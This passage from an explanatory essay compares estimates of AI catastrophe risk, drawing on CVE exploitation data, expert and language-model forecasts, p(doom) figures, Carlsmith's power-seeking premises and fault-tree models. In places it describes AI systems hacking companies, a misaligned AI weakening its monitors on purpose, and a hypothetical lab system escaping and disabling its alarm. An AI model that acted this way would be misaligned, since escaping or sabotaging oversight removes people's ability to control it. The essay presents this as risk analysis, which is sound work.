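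Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, draws the opposite lesson from much the same list of events. One of them is especially awkward for the warning argument, because Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. A warning that takes four months to reach the public is not much help if capabilities improve in the meantime. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, adds that safety fears have taken over public debate about AI roughly once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause. The arithmetic above works only if this alarm produces rules that last after people stop paying attention.

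The events don't settle how fast AI will spread through the rest of the economy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains that the theory holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. That is a large exception, because many people who expect a catastrophe expect such a break. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on the speed of progress. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. Both sides would predict a slow start, so seeing one is weak evidence for either.

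### Attack and defence in software

Software security is the best place to test the theory against data, because attackers and defenders both already use AI heavily and several organisations count the results. Researchers who find a flaw in a program can record it in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

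The doubling shows that AI has become very good at finding flaws, and that people in this field adopted it within months. This doesn't necessarily mean software has become twice as dangerous, because many of the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and developers can repair only the ones they know about. Participants in a meeting summarised in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) also said that more recorded flaws don't automatically mean more risk.

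Cornelißen also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. This is the most encouraging figure for Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that attacks have not grown faster than discoveries, which have risen sharply. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used only 14, or 1.3%, of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI.

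But the 1.4% is easy to misread. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the company found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws, some of them old, in the first half of 2026. The 1.4% is that number divided by the number of flaws published in the same period. The ratio was 1.9% a year earlier, but it can fall simply because researchers publish more flaws that no attacker would bother with.

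When attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of flaws, the number they exploit also grows. If the ratio was still 1.4% in mid-November, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by then that year, nearly three times as many as by the end of June. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found the number of exploitations had almost doubled. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, although the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at about 200.

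These counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, and Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, points out that some of the flaws attackers use never get a CVE entry. The counts also measure flaws rather than damage, and one flaw in a program that every hospital runs could do more damage than a thousand in programs that hardly anyone uses.

Finding a security flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it, and the people who do the repairs are under strain. Participants in the CVE Program meeting said that the growing number of reports, including false alarms and duplicates, was adding to the work of checking and repairing flaws. They called for more investment in repair so that it could keep up with discovery.

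Their remarks show where defenders are under pressure, but not how many flaws remain unrepaired or how serious they are. An unrepaired flaw is not an immediate danger if only the maintainers know about it, but an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

Even a finished repair protects only the people who install it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations are taking longer to repair flaws that attackers are known to be using. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker's AI can try a new method without a committee's approval. Slow adoption is a weakness here because the defenders are the ones who adopt slowly, although Narayanan and Kapoor count it as a safeguard.

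In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought it plausible, though not yet certain, that more capable agents would upset the balance, and they called for urgent action. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. Defences have held so far, in that attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, but they will keep holding only if repairs speed up. Success in software would also be limited evidence about pandemics, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day and nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

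### When the layers fail together

The one-in-100,000 figure for the pandemic plot assumed that the five layers were independent and that AI did not weaken any of them. Suppose AI helps the attacker a little at every stage, so that each layer stops 80% of attempts instead of 90%. The chance of success is then 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000, which is 32 times higher. An inspector who checked the layers one at a time might not be alarmed, because each would look only slightly worse.

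A weakness shared by all the layers does more damage. If one attempt in 100 meets a problem that defeats all five layers at once, an attempt has at least a 1% chance of success, about a thousand times the original figure, however well the layers work otherwise. A war or a financial crisis could create such a weakness by taking money and staff from the police, the regulators and the health service in the same year. *Engineering a safer world risk modelling and safety*, which draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as a process in which such weaknesses build up and make one another worse, with no single decisive moment.

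Critics of layered defence also say that attackers need to succeed only once. They are right over many attempts, although in any single attempt the defenders need only one layer to hold. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1% over a hundred attempts but nearly 10% over 10,000. The objection is strongest for hacking, where an AI can try thousands of targets with little effort and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. An attempt to make a biological weapon takes months of work and may end in arrest. Fortunately, a successful hack is much less likely to kill millions of people than a successful biological weapon.

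The hardest problem for the theory may come from its own advice to use AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI to find flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA and detect deception by other AI systems. If AI makes attacks faster, defenders will have little choice. But AI models make many of the same mistakes, so an AI screener, an AI monitor and an AI adviser to the health ministry may fail together and protect less than three independent layers would. If the AI that runs them is misaligned, it could weaken them all on purpose. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that controlling AI systems is not enough without aligning them.

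Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this danger. They warn that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They want many competing suppliers, and they want simpler, more reliable systems to oversee the most capable ones. They also expect businesses to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That incentive weakens as the mistakes become rarer. A DNA supplier that adds an AI screener to its existing staff and fixed list of banned sequences gains an extra layer of defence. But after ten years without an incident, it may decide that it no longer needs to pay for the staff and the list.

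## What do experts and forecasters estimate, and why do they disagree?

Nobody can measure in advance whether society's defences will hold against AI, so several organisations have asked large groups of people for their judgement. Their estimates of the risk range from a small fraction of 1% to more than 20%, and some well-known individuals give far higher figures. The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions.

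### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

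The panel also gave estimates for two rates of progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median estimates under rapid progress are about 12 times higher for 2030 and five times higher for 2050 and 2100. Forecasters on both sides told the Forecasting Research Institute that the main reason was that governments and everyone else would have less time to adapt.

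The 2% estimate for 2050 depends on how likely the experts think rapid progress is. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of votes, but it is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that opinion would split 23 to 77 would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would vote for "rapid". The institute reworded its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed this out. As a rough check, weighting the rapid scenario's 5% at 25% and the slow scenario's 1% at 75% gives 2%, although medians don't combine as neatly as averages.

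The rapid scenario may deserve more weight than that. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. A reader who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely would use about 3% for 2050 instead of 2%.

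The panel considers smaller AI disasters much more likely than catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The median expert considered an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity about 30 times less likely than one that meets this lower threshold.

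### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing the same kind of estimate from AI systems in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO, 2026). AIRO uses four language models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. They were the highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general capability, with only one allowed from each model family. Every week, each model searches the web, reads the sources it chooses, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO reports the median of their probabilities.

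On 10 September the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Catastrophe again meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, with AI as the "proximate cause". The 2050 estimate is three times the human experts' 2%.

Opus 5 gave 1.5% by 2050, while GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Since the median of the four models' estimates was 6%, the other two must both have been at least 4.5%, so three of the four broadly agreed. This is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had worked separately. If the models' errors are as closely correlated as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for older models, the four are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

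The timing may also explain part of the gap. The experts gave their estimates in May and June. The models' estimates came after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and two days after researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. A model that searches the web will find such warnings and probably other people's published estimates. The incidents may have provided evidence that the experts didn't have, or the models may have given too much weight to a week of heavy news coverage.

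AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The median forecast for the best model's score on the capability index in March 2027 was 176. Each forecasting model then assumed a higher score, which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% estimate to about 0.67%. The method can repeat this exercise every week for many outcomes and dates, which would be too much work for a human panel.

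### What a good forecasting record shows

The institute bases its case for trusting these numbers on how well AI systems forecast other things. Its public test, ForecastBench, includes questions about data series such as share prices and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. None of AIRO's four models comes from those companies, so the track record is partly that of other systems.

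Superforecasters objected in *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts. It points out that the human results date from July 2024, when the forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The reply also notes that in an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that it was mostly copying them.

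A more recent contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. The margin was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI systems therefore probably forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months.

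A forecast of a rare event decades away is much harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about 20 should happen. If 60 happen, the forecaster should have said 6%. A forecast of a catastrophe by 2050 can be checked against only one result. If none has happened by then, the experts' 2% forecast implies a 98% chance of that outcome, and AIRO's 6% implies a 94% chance. The outcome would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of only 1.04, which is almost no evidence.

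A model that does well by following markets has another difficulty with catastrophe, because no market reliably prices an event that the winning bettors might not survive. The nearest substitute is published expert opinion, and a model that repeats it adds nothing. A good record does show that a system can find relevant facts, weigh them sensibly and avoid elementary mistakes with probabilities. Those skills help with this question too, but they don't show whether an unprecedented technology will behave like earlier ones.

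### Why 24 risks don't make a total

The panel in Saeri and colleagues gave much higher estimates over a much shorter period. Its 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, they divided their probability among five levels of harm for each of 24 kinds of AI risk.

Assuming companies and governments took no additional precautions, the panel gave the highest grade an average probability of at least 10% within five years for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. With practical precautions, the average still exceeded 10% for five risks and 5% for all 24.

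The highest grade began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society, which is a lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. The estimates don't give a total even for this lower threshold. Eighteen risks of at least 10% add up to at least 180%, so the two limits on combined risk only narrow the total to between 21.5%, the largest single estimate, and 100%.

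Treating the risks as independent would give a combined probability of at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. That number has no better basis, although it looks more reasonable. The categories overlap, and competition is mainly a possible cause of other disasters, so the same catastrophe could be counted more than once.

Averaging across experts can also make the calculated total too high, even when the risks are independent. In an extreme case, half of the panel gives each of 18 risks a 20% chance and the other half gives each one zero. The average for every risk is 10%, so the formula again produces 85%. But the first half believe the total is about 98% and the others believe it is zero, so the panel's average total is 49%. Real panels show a weaker form of this pattern. In the institute's 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological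 and nuclear risks. Researchers who want a panel's view of the total therefore have to ask for it directly instead of calculating it from the average for each risk.

LEAP asked a question similar enough for a rough comparison. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher figure, 21.5% by late 2030, for one kind of risk alone, with the same financial threshold and a much higher one for deaths.

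The gap may come partly from harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which only the Delphi study counted, and partly from the use of averages. If nine of ten experts say 1% and the other says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

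### The 2022 tournament

An older study shows more clearly how much the estimates depend on who is asked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and offered them money for persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

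The tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the 2026 panel. The median AI expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing one by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.73% and 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were about 3% among AI experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

The 2022 experts thus estimated more than twice the risk that LEAP's experts did four years later, even though AI had improved faster than most people expected. The difference probably comes more from who was recruited than from experts changing their minds. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. About half of the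 experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unconventional beliefs, which might have raised their estimates.

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the least accurate quarter, so their track records do little to settle the disagreement.

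Superforecasters made larger errors than experts about AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors are a reason to doubt any low estimate of risk that relies on slow progress. They are a weaker reason to doubt one that relies on strong defences, because someone who misjudged how fast AI learns mathematics may still be right about how hard it is to kill 800 million people.

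Another result from the tournament slightly favours the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers were testing this skill as a possible early sign of reliability. Predicting what other forecasters think is a form of good judgement, but it is quite different from predicting what AI will do.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of panel. In a related survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as one in 10,000, than when they gave percentages. People who see percentages may assume that a sensible answer lies between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of rare events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. The two versions may also have used different examples. An employee of the institute,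 writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among people who had already thought carefully about the subject or were used to working with probabilities.

A critic replied that "smaller" covers a wide range. Even a thousandfold effect would turn an estimate of 3% into 0.003%. Ezra Karger of the institute conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to forecast very unlikely events well, and that the tournament's figures may be too high or too low. The effect doesn't show that the higher numbers are the wrong ones, because odds can anchor people too, but it is a good reason to ignore the decimal places in all of these estimates.

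### Individual estimates and their critics

Some of the people who build AI give much higher figures than the panels. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". If the risk is constant from year to year, that is at least 1% a year, compared with about 0.08% a year for the LEAP experts' estimate of 2% by 2050. Hubinger's yearly figure is at least 12 times higher, even though it is for the death of everyone and the LEAP figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity.

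Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

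People in the industry call such figures p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

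Scribner notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Many estimates also lack a time frame. Even careful people lose track of the definitions when they repeat the numbers. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades.

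In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) says she thinks such estimates are worthless, and calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". We can estimate the chance of dying in a plane crash from more than a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no comparable record to use. On this view, people trust a famous researcher's estimate because of the researcher's reputation, and averaging many baseless estimates only produces another baseless estimate. Shendruk also suspects that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting people from the harm AI already does.

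The criticism is correct that nobody has measured this risk, but calling averages useless goes too far. On the questions that have resolved, the tournament's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of typical individuals. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake they all share. A shared mistake is a serious possibility here because there has been no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from.

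People who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in many recent policy debates, people implicitly assume the risk is large enough to matter. A stated probability lets others see that assumption and challenge it. Someone who says 10% should be able to explain which pathways make up the 10% and what evidence would lower it. Most published p(doom) figures come with no such explanation, so readers have little to check.

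### Where the differences come from

The table sets the main estimates beside their definitions.

| Who gave the estimate | What counts as the outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| The same experts, if progress is slow | Same | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
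| The same experts, if progress is rapid | Same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| AIRO, median of four language models, 2026 | Same threshold, with AI as the proximate cause | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Delphi study, average of the panel, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each kind of risk separately | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks within five years; highest 21.5% |
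| 2022 tournament, median AI expert | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, median superforecaster | Same | 0.73% by 2050, 2.1% by 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, both groups | AI causes human extinction | Experts about 3%, superforecasters about 0.4%, by 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade |
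| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom", with no fixed definition | 10% to 20%, no date |

Changing only the date or the outcome in the definition can make a very large difference to an estimate. The LEAP experts' estimate is about 17 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. In the tournament's forecasts for 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction was less than a fifth of their estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts' was a quarter.

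The choice of panel has a similar effect. The tournament's experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. Comparing that 12% with the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction would overstate the disagreement as 30-fold, because the two figures are for different outcomes.

Differences in expected progress account for another factor of about five, judging by LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios. This factor overlaps with the choice of panel, because the superforecasters also expected less from AI, so the two can't simply be multiplied. Expected progress also can't explain the most extreme views. Even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median LEAP expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, far below Yampolskiy's 99.99%. And in the institute's 2023 collaboration, sceptical and worried forecasters agreed almost exactly on the chance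 of very powerful AI by 2100.

Some of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is, which would explain why the people in the tournament who were most worried about AI were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The rest is uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's questions, only about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty about the answer.

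## Can the total be built up from its parts?

Some researchers have tried to calculate the total risk from estimates of its parts, such as the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system or that a safeguard fails, instead of asking people for the total. Others can then argue about these estimates one at a time.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe. It assigns a probability to each of six premises, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

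| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 21% |
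| Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith counts the harm from all such systems together. The fourth premise covers the damage they cause "collectively", and the fifth covers power-seeking "in aggregate". No single system needs a decisive advantage, so a million systems that each took a little power could satisfy both premises. The estimate is a total, but for only one kind of danger. It leaves out people who misuse obedient AI, and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power.

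Even for power-seeking AI, Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises are true. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives only the new total, but small changes to the individual probabilities would be enough to produce it. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would bring the product to about 10% without moving any of them by more than 12 points. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes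 are out of control too*.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple stage fallacy and checked his result with a version that had only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. That version also gave about 5%. He admits this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Dividing up every kind of AI catastrophe

One way to avoid leaving out whole kinds of danger is to divide all AI catastrophes into categories so that each belongs to exactly one. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest, does this for a world in which somebody develops AGI by 2070. It estimates separately how likely a catastrophe is and whether humanity would recover.

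The first number comes from Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if it did. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay then divides by 65%, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, and gets 26%.

The essay sorts these catastrophes into 16 kinds of world, based on whether competition is intense, whether progress is fast, whether one system dominates, and whether AI is misaligned. For example, worlds with intense competition, fast progress and one dominant, misaligned system account for 60% × 50% × 60% × 70%, or 12.6%, of all AI catastrophes. For each kind of world, the essay estimates how often the catastrophe involves losing control of AI and how often humanity never recovers.

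| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| Chance that it is permanent, if it happens | 63% | 35% |
| Chance of a permanent catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% |

In this model, catastrophes in which people keep control of AI, such as a nuclear war that AI made more likely, are almost twice as common as those in which people lose control. But humanity is more likely to recover from the first kind, so the two kinds contribute about equally to existential risk. An estimate of only the chance of a catastrophe would leave out this difference in recovery.

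Dividing the 26% into 16 branches doesn't correct any error in it. If the true figure is 13%, every number in the first and last rows is twice as high as it should be. The 26% may also leave out some of the risk that belongs in the essay's total. Metaculus treated nuclear war and biological disasters as separate causes, so its forecasters may have counted an AI-assisted pandemic as a biological disaster.

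A complete list of categories also doesn't produce agreement about how much risk each one contains. The essay puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI below 5% if AGI arrives by 2070. With a 65% chance of AGI by then, that is about 3% overall, compared with Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have a more systematic method, probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into events whose probabilities they can estimate separately. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the research organisation SaferAI, describes how the nuclear industry came to use it. American regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was improbable enough to accept,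 which required estimating its probability.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full study, WASH-1400, in 1975. Critics attacked its numbers, and the commission withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events.

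An assessment begins with a hazard, a source of possible harm such as an AI model's ability to hack. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from something that has gone wrong to its possible consequences.

In the example from the first section, Cedar's careless laboratory had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. A fault tree for one year could start with the event "an experimental system escapes". Three things must all happen: the system tries to get out (50%), it finds an opening, and the alarm fails (20%). There are two possible openings, and either is enough. Staff may have left a network connection open (6%), or the system may discover a software flaw (4%). If all these events are independent:

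chance of an opening = 1 − (0.94 × 0.96) ≈ 9.8%

chance of an escape = 50% × 9.8% × 20% ≈ 1% a year

The event tree starts with the escape. Staff have an 80% chance of shutting the system down at once. If they fail, defences elsewhere have an 80% chance of containing the system after some damage. In the remaining 4% of cases (20% × 20%), the escape leads to a catastrophe. With about a 1% chance of an escape each year, the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.04%, which adds up to roughly 1% by 2050.

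Cedar can also use the trees to decide where to spend money. Halving the alarm's failure rate would halve the whole risk, while eliminating the software flaw would cut it by less than 40%, because the open connection would remain.

Nobody knows inputs like these exactly, so in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess and a range for each one. A computer then picks a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. This gives a spread of possible risks instead of a single number. For instance, if Cedar's alarm might fail anywhere from 5% to 50% of the time, the yearly chance of an escape runs from about 0.2% to 2.4%.

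### Adapting the method to AI

Nuclear engineers can look up how often a pump or valve has failed. AI developers have no such records for most of the events that matter, and they can't take a neural network apart into components with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that an AI system may fail in ways that no engineer put in the diagram. They compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

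Cedar's fault tree has this weakness because it assumes that the alarm is equally likely to fail however the system gets out. But a system clever enough to find an unknown software flaw may be clever enough to switch off the alarm. If it always did so after finding a flaw, the chance of an escape would rise from 1% to about 2.6% a year, even though each opening would be as unlikely as before.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond by searching for hazards more widely and claiming less precision. Assessors go through what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, write down their assumptions, and collect the results in a report card.

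Broad probability bands avoid false precision and are good enough to separate a serious danger from a trivial one, but they are much less useful for estimating a total. If ten independent risks each fell in a band from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one occurring could be anywhere from 9.6% to 65%.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI's most detailed work tries to put narrower numbers on one kind of misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. One covers criminals who lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. Each model calculates:

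yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, such as getting into the network and then gaining an administrator's powers. Because the formula multiplies its four factors, the damage would roughly double if AI raised each of them by 20%.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor in the ransom model would change if attackers had AI that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five experts.

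With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for espionage by the most skilled state hackers and for ransom attacks on large companies. The imaginary experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder these attackers, which is possible. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. Their narrower ranges excluded the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average.

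Both human and imaginary experts estimated the ransom model, so their answers can be compared directly. The humans expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also made some odd choices. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the earlier number.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for comparing the steps of an attack, so that defenders can see which ones AI makes easier. They would be hard to fit into an estimate of total catastrophic risk, because they measure average yearly losses in dollars. An average of $1 billion a year could come from steady fraud or from a small chance each year of a trillion-dollar disaster. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their nine narrow models don't add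 up to all cybercrime.

### The example of epidemics

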